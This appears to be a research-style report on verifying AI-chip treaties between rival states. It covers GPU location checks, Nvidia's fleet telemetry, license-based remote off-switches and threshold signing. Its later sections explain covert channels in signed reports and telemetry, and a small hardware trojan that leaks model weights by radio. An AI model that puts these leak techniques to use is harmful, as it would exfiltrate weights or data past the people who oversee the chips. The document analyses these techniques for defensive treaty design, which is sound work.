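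Of the location checks, physical inspection reveals the most about a site. Inspectors learn the address, see the layout and the guards, and may notice equipment unrelated to the treaty. However, they can check a site that doesn't respond to pings, and inspections happen only when someone orders them.

### Nvidia's fleet software

Nvidia already collects much of the data described above through Fleet Intelligence, a free service that lets owners of its data center chips monitor them. A small program on each server, called an agent, sends readings to Nvidia's cloud. Nvidia has published the agent's source code and says it can't change anything on the server. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* points out that the software can therefore find a chip in the wrong country but can't switch it off.

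Nvidia's original announcement presented the service as an optional maintenance tool and emphasized overheating, power use and failing parts. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reported that on November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that rent out GPUs to use the tool, to help combat smuggling. According to Voltgrid News, the tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs, customers can use it to verify chip locations in audits by the US Bureau of Industry and Security, and Nvidia has not stated whether the bureau will get data outside those audits.

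NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale* lists what the agent sends. The table of facts about each machine has no field for location, but the other fields go a long way toward supplying it:

| Data sent | What it could reveal to a rival |
|---|---|
| Public internet address | The network's owner and the rough location |
| Serial number and unique identifier of each GPU | Which chips these are, and who bought them |
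| Private addresses and hardware network addresses | Which machines belong to the same internal network |
| Hostname | Whatever the staff call their machines, perhaps after a project or a building |
| Time of last startup | Power cuts and update schedules |
| GPU memory in use | An upper limit on the size of the model |

The service also lets owners group their machines into "compute zones", each representing one physical or cloud location. Owners who fill these in give Nvidia's cloud a list of their sites and the number of chips at each. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system uses both communication delays and server readings to check whether chips are where they should be.

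A Malaysian cloud company may accept this in exchange for access to Nvidia's chips, but for a state under a treaty, it is a warning that a system's purpose can change. Within about a year, an optional tool for finding faulty parts became a compulsory tool for enforcing American law, and the data it collects was suitable for both from the beginning. A state can use the published source code to check what the agent sends today, but publishing the code doesn't limit what Nvidia or the US government may later do with the data.

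The software can monitor Hopper GPUs such as the H100, but according to Nvidia it performs attestation only on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs. For older chips, the record relies on reports from the server's software, which the owner controls.

### Fingerprints in place of keys

To remove the risk of a stolen key, Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes identifying each GPU by physical features of its hardware. In small tests, the method recognized previously measured chips with up to 100 percent accuracy.

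A fingerprint appeals to the inspected state because it doesn't depend on a secret number that the chip's maker may have copied. Nvidia couldn't fake evidence that a Chinese chip was in the wrong place merely by signing a message, although it might still measure chips before delivery and try to imitate their fingerprints.

Nobody can change a chip's fingerprint, so anyone who has the measurements and can get the chip to repeat the test can keep recognizing it. Fingerprinting would therefore remove the protection that pseudonyms provide, unless a protected facility compared the fingerprints and released only the result.

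Small tests also can't show how well the method would work on a national fleet. If only one in 10,000 comparisons between different chips gave a false match, searching 100,000 stored fingerprints would still produce about ten false matches for every chip checked.

### Answers that reveal less

The simplest protection is for the check to return only a yes or no on whether the chip is in the permitted zone. The zone has to stay fixed, like the list of approved firmware. If the inspecting state could redraw it for each check, nine answers would be enough to narrow a site's location in a country of a million square kilometers to an area of about 2,000 square kilometers, which is already finer than pings can measure. The treaty should therefore define the zones and make them large.

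Even if the official result is only a yes or a no, someone has to measure the delays behind it, and an inspecting state that runs the landmarks will have the raw timings and addresses. For an American system, CSET recommends that a certified third party run the landmarks and reporting servers to avoid conflicts of interest. Supporters of the Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress that would require location checks, stress that companies would keep the data and notify the government only of credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to the CAIS Action Fund. Between rival states, the third party would have to be one that neither state could pressure, which rules out an American chip company.

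The inspected state could run the landmarks itself, but it could then make a distant chip look close by reporting shorter times than the landmarks measured. The calculation by Sheng and colleagues still works if some landmarks report false times, but not if one state controls them all. The two states could each run some of the landmarks, or build sealed ones together.

A site could use a zero-knowledge proof to show the inspecting state that a chip is inside the zone without revealing the landmarks' timings. The landmarks would sign their timings and send them only to the site, which would use them to produce the proof. The calculation is tiny compared with running a language model, so speed shouldn't be an obstacle. The landmark operators would still see the timings, so the proof protects the site only if they don't pass them on.

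A site could also hide its chips behind a gateway, a single server that answers the outside landmarks and times replies from the chips inside. By the same distance rule, a reply within 10 microseconds puts a chip within a kilometer of the gateway. Few chips may be able to sign that fast, though, and a reply that takes a millisecond shows only that the chip is within 100 kilometers. If engineers can make the replies fast enough, only one address would be visible to the landmarks instead of 10,000, and the gateway could report a count of chips under fresh pseudonyms.

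Another approach is for the inspected state to declare its permitted sites and for each chip to show that it is near one of them, ideally without showing which. To keep even the list secret, the state could hand over a salted hash of each site's coordinates and reveal the coordinates of a few sites that inspectors choose at random. If there were 200 sites and inspectors chose ten new ones each year, exposing them all would take 20 years. However, the check is weak. If two of the 200 entries were false, ten random choices would have only about a 10 percent chance of finding at least one of them.

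Less frequent checks also reduce the leak. Daily checks reveal the date of a transfer to within a day, while quarterly checks reveal it only to within three months. A large cluster takes weeks to move and reconnect, so the inspecting state loses little by waiting. But if that state could choose when to check, it might demand a check during a crisis to see whether its rival was dispersing its chips. To prevent this, the states could use a shared lottery to set the dates, with an agreed maximum number of checks per year.

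### Sites that can't answer and sites that needn't

Secret military computers are often air-gapped, meaning they have no connection to any outside network. Pings can't reach them, and connecting them for verification would remove their main defense against intruders. The CAIS Action Fund mentions periodic on-site audits as the alternative for such data centers. A company may accept audits, but an army would have to let foreign inspectors visit a secret site, whereas a ping would reveal only its approximate location.

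States will therefore probably demand exemptions for some military sites. If a state claims exemptions chip by chip, it gives its rival a list of its military's chips. Claiming only a total number of exempt chips is safer. If a state has 100,000 registered chips and 99,000 respond to location checks under pseudonyms, the inspecting state learns that the other 1,000 are exempt, but not which ones.

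The loophole grows with the number of exempt chips. At 40 percent utilization, 20,000 exempt chips could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 145 days, while 1,000 would need almost eight years. A small exemption would therefore let an army run finished models but not secretly train one of the largest models.

The cap works only if the exempt building holds no more than 1,000 chips. A state could add 30,000 smuggled or undeclared chips, and inspectors would not be allowed inside to find them. But 31,000 chips draw about 31 megawatts, while 1,000 draw about one. The two states could limit the building's power supply and put a meter outside the fence. The meter's daily totals would reveal an excess that large but almost nothing about the work inside.

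## Remote disablement as a weapon and designs that deny it

A failed location check may only lead inspectors to ask questions, but some proposals would also stop the chip from working. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that governments require new AI chips to prove their location in order to function. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes chips that disable themselves when their license expires or when they sense sustained unexpected movement. Both proposals are mainly meant to prevent smuggling, but an honest state that moved its chips into bunkers at the start of a war could also trigger a shutdown.

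Such rules would also let the operators of landmark servers disable chips remotely. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, point out that if a chip needs a landmark's reply to run, the landmark's operator can shut it down by ignoring its pings. They suggest making the pings anonymous and letting chips accept replies from the landmarks of several states.

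### Stop commands and expiring licenses

The two ways to disable a chip remotely are to send it a stop command and to withhold its operating license. A stop command works within seconds if it arrives, but the chip's owner can block it by unplugging the cable or shielding the building. Petrie and colleagues consider an expiring license the only reliable kind of remote off-switch because it disables the chip without a message that the owner could block.

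An expiring license gives the inspected state some warning. If licenses last 30 days, the state may have weeks to negotiate or find other chips, whereas a hidden stop command gives it no time. A chip could have both, since firmware that checks licenses might also contain a secret command. Chinese regulators have raised a similar suspicion about Nvidia's H20, and Nvidia denies it.

Hardware licensing is already used commercially. Ansari gives the example of Intel On Demand, which unlocks extra processor features. Ansari says that off-switches able to withstand a hostile owner still need research and development. He rates remote disablement as politically speculative because many states would refuse to accept it.

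### A license cycle

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, gives a detailed design. Each AI chip contains thousands of small circuits called security blocks, and each block needs its own licenses:

1. The block generates a random 128-bit number.
2. The chip collects these numbers from its blocks and sends them to the license issuer, probably through the chip's owner.
3. The issuer signs each number with its private key. The result is a license that is valid only for that number.
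4. The block checks the signature with a public key that is a permanent part of the circuit. If the signature is valid, the block adds an agreed amount to its usage allowance.
5. The block subtracts one from the allowance for every operation it permits.
6. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops working until it gets a new license.

Each block does a small but essential job, such as adding numbers or routing data, so the chip's results are wrong if any part of it stops. To use the chip without a license, an attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits next to them. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5 percent of an H100.

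The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip is switched on. A short power cut therefore erases a license that had weeks left, and every chip at the site needs a new one before it can work again.

The permanent public key is also a risk for the inspected state, which can't switch its chips to another issuer if it falls out with the current one. Petrie made the key permanent so that nobody could install the wrong one after manufacture, by accident or on purpose.

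### Licenses in firmware

An earlier and simpler design, from *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024), puts the license check in the chip's firmware. Each license is a small file with the chip's identifier, a license number and an allowed number of clock cycles. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, about a week of work at 1.7 billion cycles per second. The chip accepts a license only if the license number is higher than any it has used before.

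These licenses don't depend on a random number from the chip, so the issuer can sign several in advance and the chip can store them. If the power is cut, the owner then loses only the rest of the current license. But this design is easier to defeat, because a physical attack on one part of the chip may be enough.

The firmware design is also more worrying for the inspected state because it could work on chips the state already owns. Petrie estimated that existing chips could support it within a year through an update, and Nvidia's published description of the H100 suggests that the chip has the necessary security features. The chip's maker signs the firmware, which contains the license issuer's public key. By accepting the maker's updates, a state could therefore get an off-switch in chips it bought without one, and the maker could later change who issues the licenses.

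### How a state could lose the use of its chips

The simplest attack is to stop issuing licenses during a crisis. If licenses last a week and only the inspecting state can renew them, all the inspected state's chips will have stopped by the eighth day. The inspecting state can hide that this is deliberate by blaming a technical fault or saying that it is looking into a possible violation.

A state that refused to sign anyone else's licenses could do more damage if it had already found a way around the licenses on its own chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that such a state could use the refusal to increase its advantage.

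A thief who steals the issuer's key can sign unlimited licenses, which mainly harms the inspecting state, but can't stop any chips with the theft alone. To stop them, an attacker would have to destroy every copy of the key, which Petrie notes would disable the chips permanently. The inspected state has more to fear from the theft of the maker's firmware key, because the thief could use it to shut the chips down.

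Mistakes could be as harmful as attacks. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips might have to install new firmware every three months or stop working. If an update had a serious fault, every chip in the country could install it within three months. Testing each update on a few hundred chips first would help, but there might not be time to do that for an urgent security fix.

An outsider could also cut the connection that delivers the licenses. Petrie suggests licenses that last for days, with satellite links or couriers as backup. In the embedded design, the outsider could also cut the site's power, and the chips would then need new licenses immediately.

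Even if the issuer never withholds a license, the threat of doing so gives it leverage. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman showed how states at the hubs of economic networks can use that position to coerce others, and *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) applies their work to frontier AI. Under the agreement described in Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), the states that produce the latest chips could require every chip to have a part that needs an ongoing signed certificate. In any dispute with those states, a country outside the agreement would then have to consider whether they might stop issuing certificates for its chips.

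How much a shutdown would hurt depends on what the chips are doing. A company that loses its chips during a training run can resume from the last saved copy of the weights, so it mostly loses time. But systems that people rely on from minute to minute would fail at once. If a hospital used AI chips to sort scans by urgency, its doctors would have to go back to reading them in order of arrival. A bank that used them to detect fraud would have to delay payments or let them through unchecked. An army might lose its drones or its analysis of satellite images. *International Security Applications* observes that whoever controls the AI systems of a largely AI-based military in effect controls the country.

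### The F-35 and Starshield

In early 2025, a rumor spread that the United States could remotely disable the F-35 fighter jets it had sold to its allies. Lockheed Martin's *There Is No Kill Switch Pentagon Denies F35 Rumours* says the rumor seems to have started on social media, without evidence. On March 18, the Pentagon office that runs the program said, "There is no kill switch." Switzerland's defense department had already said that nobody could block its jets from outside, and that Switzerland needed no one's consent to use them to defend itself. TWZ's *You Don’t Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* also found no evidence of a switch.

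The denials didn't address a more ordinary form of dependence. As TWZ's headline suggests, a supplier can cripple the jets without a kill switch, because they depend on a worldwide supply of spare parts. Gizmodo's *The Pentagon Denies the F-35 Has a Kill Switch* argues that the jet's software demands amount to the same thing. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that two American allies, Canada and Portugal, were publicly reconsidering their future fighter purchases amid tensions with Washington. According to Gizmodo, neither mentioned a kill switch, so distrust of the supplier was apparently enough. AI chips also depend on their maker for security fixes and replacements, so removing the license check would not make a state fully independent.

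An outside party did restrict the use of Starshield, the military version of SpaceX's Starlink satellite network. Marinero, in *The F-35's Software Dependencies*, writes that in October 2026 Ukrainian forces reported a speed limit of about 160 kilometers per hour on their Starshield terminals, which disrupted fast drones. Elon Musk said the US military and ultimately the president decide such limits. Reports differed on whether the White House, the Pentagon or Musk himself was responsible for this one.

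Starshield resembles a cloud service more than a chip. Its terminals are useless without the supplier's satellites, so whoever controls the network can always restrict them. A chip in a state's own building can run without outside help, unless it was designed to require a license. An operating license would therefore give its issuer the kind of power over chips that a satellite network's controller already has over terminals.

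### Sharing the power to sign

One remedy is to divide the power to sign licenses among several parties. Baker and colleagues recommend that any enforcement action require approval from more than one party.

Suppose that there are *n* shares of signing power and that each license needs *m* of them. A group with *s* shares can issue licenses if *s* ≥ *m*. It can block them if everyone else together has fewer than *m* shares:

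*n* − *s* < *m*, which means *s* > *n* − *m*

*International Security Applications* puts the number needed to block new rules at *n* − *m*, which is one too low. If a license needs three of five shares, a group with two can't block it, because the others still have three.

Suppose the inspected and inspecting states have two shares each, and a neutral body has one. The table shows how control of the inspected state's chips depends on the number of shares required.

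| Shares required, out of 5 | Who can keep the chips running | Who can stop them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Either state alone | Nobody, unless the inspected state agrees |
| 3 | Any two of the three parties | The inspecting state and the neutral body together |
| 4 | Both states together | The inspecting state alone |
| 5 | All three together | The inspecting state alone, or the neutral body alone |

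A threshold of three shares is the only one that allows enforcement without giving either state a veto. But the neutral body then decides every dispute, so both states have a strong reason to bribe or threaten it. It also can't stay out of a dispute by abstaining, because the inspected state would then need the inspecting state's signature, giving the inspecting state a veto. The same happens if someone bombs the neutral body's office. To guard against this, the neutral body could sign licenses well in advance and leave them with the inspected state, which would complete them with its own two shares.

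If issuing a license requires three of five key shares, a thief has to steal three to forge licenses, and a saboteur has to destroy three to prevent new ones from being issued. Backup copies of the shares make sabotage harder but theft easier.

*International Security Applications* proposes that all the major states would have to approve new firmware, but a majority, or even a single state, could extend the life of the current version. No state could then impose new restrictions by itself or shut everything down by refusing to negotiate. With only three approvers and a majority rule, however, two could still act together against the third.

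If one signature were enough for an extension, a state could agree to stricter rules and secretly extend the old ones for some of its data centers. Chips could report their firmware version, but this wouldn't help with chips the state claimed to have lost. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that a signature proves that somebody approved an update, but proving that nobody did would probably require evidence from every device that contains the private key.

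No division of shares protects against a hidden stop circuit, because the circuit can stop the chip even when no one refuses a license. Petrie suggests taking apart and imaging a random sample of finished chips, but Harack and colleagues consider a complete check of this kind infeasible for the most advanced chips.

### Licenses that expire slowly

Longer licenses give the inspected state more time to respond to a cutoff. If each license lasts *L* days and the renewal dates are spread evenly, the share of chips still running *t* days after the last renewal is

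1 − *t*/*L*

With 180-day licenses, a site with 10,000 chips would lose about 56 chips a day. The table compares this with shorter licenses.

| Days after the cutoff | 180-day licenses | 30-day licenses | 7-day licenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 97% | 86% |
| 7 | 96% | 77% | 0% |
| 30 | 83% | 0% | 0% |
| 90 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 180 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Staggering the licenses' expiry dates matters as much as their length. If all the licenses expired on July 1, the issuer could wait until late June to start a dispute, and the inspected state would have only a few days before they all expired.

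The eight chips in a server should expire together, though. If each had its own date, only 23 percent of servers would have all eight chips running after 30 days (0.83^8 ≈ 0.23). Large models often need every chip in a server, so the site could lose most of its useful capacity within the first month.

Long licenses also have to survive a power cut, but those in Petrie's embedded design don't. The chip would need memory that keeps the remaining allowance when the power is off and that the owner can't alter. Petrie's 2024 paper notes that the most secure memory on existing chips may have room to record only tens or hundreds of used licenses.

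This protection slows the inspecting state's enforcement. At the cutoff, the average chip has half its license left, so 100,000 chips with 180-day licenses would have 9 million chip-days remaining. Running at 10¹⁵ operations per second each and 40 percent utilization, they could perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations before the last one stopped. A state that began a forbidden run of 10²⁶ operations on the day of the cutoff could finish it in about 32 days.

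To prevent this, licenses would have to last less than about 58 days for 100,000 chips, or about 580 days for 10,000 chips. A treaty could therefore give small sites very long licenses and reserve short ones for the largest clusters, as long as small sites couldn't combine their chips for one run.

### Slowdowns, spare licenses and air gaps

An expired license could slow a chip down without stopping it. Ansari describes a proposal from the research organization RAND in which unlicensed chips drop to 1 percent of their normal performance. This would still prevent a forbidden training run, because a 29-day run would take almost eight years. But the slowed chips would be of little use to their owner in an emergency, since an answer that normally takes two seconds would take more than three minutes.

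Petrie and colleagues describe a fallback that would better protect hospitals and similar users. Chips without a license could still run at full speed in small clusters with slow outside connections, or run particular models that the authorities had permanently approved. A hospital could then keep using its model whatever happened between the two governments. However, nobody could reliably force owners to update these basic permissions, so any loophole would remain open, and the authorities couldn't withdraw their approval from a model that later turned out to be dangerous.

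The inspected state could also keep spare licenses, enough for perhaps 90 days, in its own safe under seals that inspectors check periodically. If the inspected state broke the seals, the inspecting state would find out, but the chips would keep running. The firmware design allows for spares, but the main embedded design doesn't, because the issuer can't sign a random number that a block hasn't generated yet. Petrie also sketches a block that uses its own identifier and a counter instead of a random number. Its requests would be predictable, so the issuer could sign them in advance.

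In his 2024 paper, Petrie treats stockpiling licenses as an attack. He suggests that before regulators issue more licenses, they could require signed evidence that a chip has used its old ones. Two states could use the same evidence to check that neither had more unused licenses than a treaty allowed.

An air gap blocks mass stop commands but doesn't have to prevent license renewals. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* notes that licenses can arrive through any channel. The embedded design sends out about 10 kilobytes per request, presumably for each chip, so requests from 10,000 chips would total about 100 megabytes, which fits on a memory stick. If licenses lasted only a few days, however, couriers would have to make a trip every few days, so an isolated site needs long licenses or a supply of spares.

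### Licenses that the inspecting state can see but not refuse

Baker and colleagues briefly describe an arrangement that prevents the inspecting state from disabling chips remotely. The inspected state approves its own licenses, so the inspecting state can't refuse any. It signs them on a small number of its own chips that both sides know about. The inspecting state monitors all communication with those chips, so it knows about every license.

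The license then helps detect hidden chips. If a state has declared 10,000 chips and its signing chips issue licenses for 13,000, then 3,000 chips are undeclared. A secret data center has to reveal that it exists or stop working when its licenses expire.

This depends on the signing keys staying inside the signing chips. If the inspected state had a secret copy, it could issue licenses that nobody saw. The inspecting state would therefore want to watch the keys being created, in hardware that can't release them. The inspecting state would also learn something about the site from the licenses, as it does from attestation reports, unless the two states agreed to show it only a total.

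The signing chips would also be an obvious target for sabotage, because destroying them would eventually stop every other chip. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping backups in highly secure places. But the inspecting state would have to verify their locations, so it would know where to strike in a war. Long licenses would reduce this danger, because the inspected state's other chips would keep running while it repaired the system.

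### Enforcement or detection alone

Nearly every protection described here would also help a state that wanted to cheat. Long licenses and spares let a state keep running a forbidden project after it is discovered, and a state that signs its own licenses can do so indefinitely.

Those who want enforcement argue that detecting violations isn't enough. *International Security Applications* points out that verification works only if the threat of punishment can make the other side comply. A terrorist group that has smuggled chips may not care about punishment, and a government could claim that some of its chips had gone missing while using them in secret. Licenses would eventually make such chips useless. CNAS also sees licenses as a way to deal with owners who refuse a legally required check. Petrie considers a sudden discovery, such as that a common training method produces power-seeking AI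 able to develop biological weapons. Governments could then stop the dangerous work quickly, even at sites they hadn't found.

Built-in rules may also be more private than verification, according to Petrie and colleagues. If a chip, or a sealed server around it, blocks violations, inspectors have less reason to examine the inspected state's work. A state that fears espionage more than a shutdown might reasonably prefer built-in rules.

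Supporters of verification that only detects violations can cite nuclear inspections as a precedent. As Ansari notes, the International Atomic Energy Agency works with the consent of its member states and can't remotely disable a nuclear facility by itself. When it finds a violation, governments decide how to respond.

*International Security Applications* takes the possible uses of enforcement seriously but concludes that an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable. Under such an agreement, a state that notices its rival cheating can respond in kind immediately. If locks on the chips enforce the agreement instead, a state that has secretly learned to break them can use its chips freely while its rival's are still locked.

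A simple calculation shows how much remote disablement could matter. Suppose a state values keeping today's balance of power at 1, winning an AI race at 1.5, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe at 0. If the state breaks the agreement, the race ends in catastrophe with probability *c*, and otherwise the state wins with probability *p*. Breaking the agreement is then worth 1.5 × *p* × (1 − *c*). If the first to cheat has a 75 percent chance of winning, staying in the agreement is better whenever the risk of catastrophe is above about 11 percent. *International Security Applications* gives a similar figure, 10 percent. If locking the other side's chips raised the cheater's chance of winning to 90 percent, the risk would have to be above about 26 percent to deter cheating.

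The argument fails if a state could gain a decisive advantage within hours of breaking the rules, since the other side would have no time to respond. *International Security Applications* described such a rapid advantage as implausible in June 2025. The argument also doesn't apply to smugglers and terrorists, who are not parties to the agreement. Licenses are therefore much easier to justify against them than between two large states that can retaliate against each other.

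Petrie and colleagues describe a compromise in which each state commits its own chips to certain rules for a fixed period. The owner can't cancel the commitment early, but no outsider gains power over the chips. Each state could promise to renew its commitment some time before it expires, so that a failure to renew would warn the other side. The arrangement works only for rules that a chip can check by itself, such as a limit on the size of a training run.

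Two states could also restrict enforcement to missing chips. If the inspected state reports that it has lost 200 chips, both states agree that nobody will issue licenses for them. An honest state loses nothing by this, since it no longer has the chips. If the state has actually moved them to a secret site, it loses the use of them, provided the other state can verify that nobody has secretly signed licenses for them.

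## Hidden messages in verification reports

In 1978 the United States was considering a plan to let the Soviet Union count its Minuteman missiles without learning where they were. Gustavus Simmons recalls in *The history of subliminal channels* (1998) that the missiles were to be housed in a field of 1,000 silos. Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, noticed that the signed reports from the silos could reveal the missiles' positions.

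*Nuclear Command and Control*, a textbook chapter by Ross Anderson, describes a plan to move 100 American missiles at random among 1,000 silos in giant trucks. Nobody watching could tell whether a truck was loaded, so the Soviets would have to hit every silo to destroy the missiles in a surprise attack. A Soviet sensor in each silo would detect whether a missile was there, sign that one-bit answer and send it to Moscow through an American monitoring station. Moscow could then count the full silos without knowing which ones they were.

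ScienceBlogs' *The mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018) describes a version in which each sensor had a serial number, and only the Americans knew which silo it belonged to. A sensor needed only ten more bits to identify its silo, because ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possibilities. If a rigged sensor could detect its position and hid one of these bits in each report, the Soviets could match its serial number to a silo after ten reports. They could then tell from each later report whether that silo was full, however often the trucks moved the missiles.

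The United States never used the plan. According to ScienceBlogs, Simmons attributed this to the cost, and the National Security Agency thought the leak would have been easy to prevent. Some of the history is uncertain because Simmons wrote his account about 20 years later, partly from notes he no longer understood. One reader of the blog suspects that the missiles were really the newer MX.

### Why a valid signature can hide bits

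Simmons called this kind of leak a subliminal channel, meaning a covert channel inside a valid cryptographic message. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) explains it with a sensor that has two secret keys. The sensor can encrypt the word "missile" with either key, and a single public key decrypts both results. The Americans decrypt the message, find the word they expected and pass it on. The Soviets know both secret keys, so they can tell which one the sensor used and read a hidden bit, 0 for the first key or 1 for the second.

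The same reasoning applies to any report. If a report has *N* equally acceptable forms and the receiver can tell them apart, the choice of form can carry

log₂ *N* bits

Two forms can hide one bit, and 1,024 forms can hide ten.

In some systems, hiding bits in a message makes it easier to forge. Suppose the receiver accepts a message as genuine if it ends in 16 expected bits, so a forger has one chance in 65,536 of guessing right. If ten of those bits carry a secret instead, the receiver can check only six, and the forger's chance rises to one in 64.

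Many digital signature schemes avoid this drawback by mixing a new random number into each signature, so one report has a vast number of valid signatures. Simmons looked at one such scheme, ElGamal, in which a signed message is three times as long as the message alone. One third carries the message, another third is enough to prove who sent it, and the last third is free for a secret. Detecting the secret can be as hard as breaking the signature scheme.

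How much the receiver can extract depends on whether it knows the signer's private key. With the key, it can recover the entire random number, which is 256 bits or longer in many current schemes. Simmons pointed out in a 1993 abstract, copied to the Cypherpunks mailing list as *Subliminal Channels in the Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA)*, that such a receiver could also forge the signer's signature. Most conspirators would hesitate to give each other that power, but a chipmaker that kept copies of its chips' keys already has it. A single report from a rigged chip could then give the chipmaker a complete 256-bit key to something else.

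A receiver without the private key can read only what is visible in the finished signature, so the chip has to keep trying random numbers until the signature contains the right pattern. Hiding *b* bits this way takes about 2^*b* tries. *The Newton Channel*, by Anderson, Vaudenay and colleagues, estimates about a thousand tries for ten bits. Forty bits would take about a trillion.

A chip that hides ten bits in one report a day could reveal its site's 42-bit location in five days and a 256-bit key in 26. But 10,000 such chips would need more than 200,000 years to send out a model with a trillion weights. Cryptographers showed in the 1990s that a rigged device can also leak its own private key in two signatures.

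Cryptographers have disagreed about how much the choice of signature scheme matters. Simmons called the US government's Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA) the best setting for hidden messages found so far. Anderson and colleagues replied that DSA leaves less room for them than ElGamal does, because it closes a third, wider channel that they had found in ElGamal. The difference hardly matters for a treaty, since both schemes have room for ten hidden bits.

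### Free choices in a chip's report

A chip's report contains many free choices besides the random number in its signature. The table gives examples.

| Free choice | Example | Bits it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Random number in the signature | 256 bits long, and the receiver has the private key | 256 |
| Random number in the signature | The receiver lacks the key, and the chip makes about 1,000 tries | 10 |
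| Padding, the filler that brings a message to a standard length | 100 bytes that may contain anything | 800 |
| Order | Eight chips report in any order | 15 |
| Order | 10,000 chips report in any order | 118,000 |
| Timing | The report may leave at any of 1,000 distinguishable moments | 10 |
| Error messages | The chip may return any of 16 error codes | 4 |

The order of the reports can hide so much data because *n* chips can report in *n*! different orders (*n* × (*n* − 1) × … × 1), a number that grows extremely fast with *n*. If a rigged server collected the reports from 10,000 chips and chose the order in which to send them on, a single round could carry a user's long conversation with a model, even though every report would be true and have a valid signature.

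Telemetry has the same weakness, because the last digits of a temperature or power reading are mostly noise. At nine readings a second per chip, the rate in Rahman and Tajdari's study, 10,000 chips would leak 180,000 bits a second if they replaced the two lowest bits of every reading with stolen data. The record would look slightly noisier. Leaking a trillion-weight model at that rate would take 514 days. Ten megabytes of training code would take about seven and a half minutes, if the code passed through the chips at all.

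A message hidden in temperature readings is harder to catch than a false usage log, because inspectors can repeat a calculation and compare the results, but they can't go back and measure a past temperature again.

### A circuit that leaked weights by radio

All these leaks require someone to have tampered with the hardware or its firmware. *Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels* (Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated that a small malicious circuit can steal model weights from a device that has both an AI accelerator and Wi-Fi.

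The attack requires connecting the memory that holds the model weights to the chip's radio transmitter, and altering the transmitter to hide one byte of the weights in the opening signal of each transmission. On the test board, the altered transmitter used about 1 percent more logic than the original. The intended receiver got its data with no more errors than before, while a second radio nearby collected the hidden bytes.

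The researchers leaked four models, one of them in two versions, ranging in size from 61 kilobytes to 22 megabytes. They calculated a leakage rate of 3,105 bytes per second on a busy connection. At that rate, leaking the smallest model takes 20 seconds and leaking the largest takes just under two hours.

With a strong signal, fewer than one bit in 100 million arrived wrong, and the stolen copies were as accurate as the originals. At the weakest signal that still supports fast, reliable Wi-Fi, about seven bits in 10,000 were wrong, which badly damaged every model except the smallest. The thief could repair the damage by recording the model nine times and taking the majority value of each bit. For the largest model, that would take about 18 hours.

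The experiment tested the radio link more than the theft, because the board was too small to include an AI accelerator and the researchers supplied the weights from outside. The thief also needs to know the model's architecture already and to be within Wi-Fi range, roughly 30 to 50 meters indoors. Chips in large data centers normally have no radio. Even if they had one, sending a trillion-weight model at this rate would take about ten years, though sending a 256-bit key would take a hundredth of a second.

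An inspected state should worry about how little circuitry was necessary. Barbaza and colleagues expect the owner of a chip with a hidden circuit to have little chance of finding it. Taking the chip apart destroys it, and checking its power use requires a chip known to be clean for comparison. An AI detector has recognized known kinds of hidden radio signal, but it may miss a new kind. Tools that trace where data can flow inside a chip design could find the connection between the weights and the transmitter, but they need the design files, which the owner doesn't have. A treaty could require the maker to show both states these files, although the factory might still build a chip that doesn't match them.

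### Taking the choices away

An inspected state that can't be sure its chips are clean can still try to leave a rigged chip nothing to choose.

A chip could hide a message in a report's signature through its choice of the random number used to sign. In a deterministic scheme, the chip instead calculates this number from the report and its private key, so an honest chip always signs the same report the same way. But nobody without the key can tell whether the chip followed the rule, because any other number would also have produced a valid signature. A unique signature is safer because the public key accepts only one signature for each report. *Nuclear Command and Control* recommends RSA, a well-known scheme that needs no random number. The site can check each signature before sending it on and block any that fail.

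Even then, a rigged chip could hide a message in its public key when it creates the key pair, so both states should contribute to that step.

Where a protocol does need random numbers, the two states can generate them together. Each state picks a number and gives the other a salted hash of it, which commits the state to its choice. Both then reveal their numbers and combine them. If either state picked its number at random, the combined number is random too, and neither state could have controlled it.

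This also protects the inspected state from incoming messages. For each attestation, the inspecting state sends the chip a nonce that is supposed to be random. The nonce could instead be a secret command for a hidden circuit to shut the chip down or start leaking. If the chip receives only a nonce the two states generated together, no such command can get through.

Signing with a number that the chip and the site both contribute to takes more care, because anyone who knows the whole number can work out the chip's private key. The chip therefore has to keep its part secret while the site checks that the signature includes both parts. By 1988 cryptographers had described a practical authentication system that removed the subliminal channel almost completely.

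Fixed formats and schedules remove most of the other choices in the table. Padding is always zeros, chips report in the order of their identifiers, every report is sent at an agreed second, and all faults produce the same error message. But this also means an honest site can't use the report to explain what went wrong.

Telemetry is harder to fix, because a reading that could never vary would be useless, but the states can make the readings coarser. If each chip reported its nine readings once a minute and each reading had only four possible values, 10,000 chips could leak at most 3,000 bits a second. Leaking a trillion-weight model would then take about 85 years, compared with 64 days for the detailed readings. But coarser readings also hide more violations, as the power studies found.

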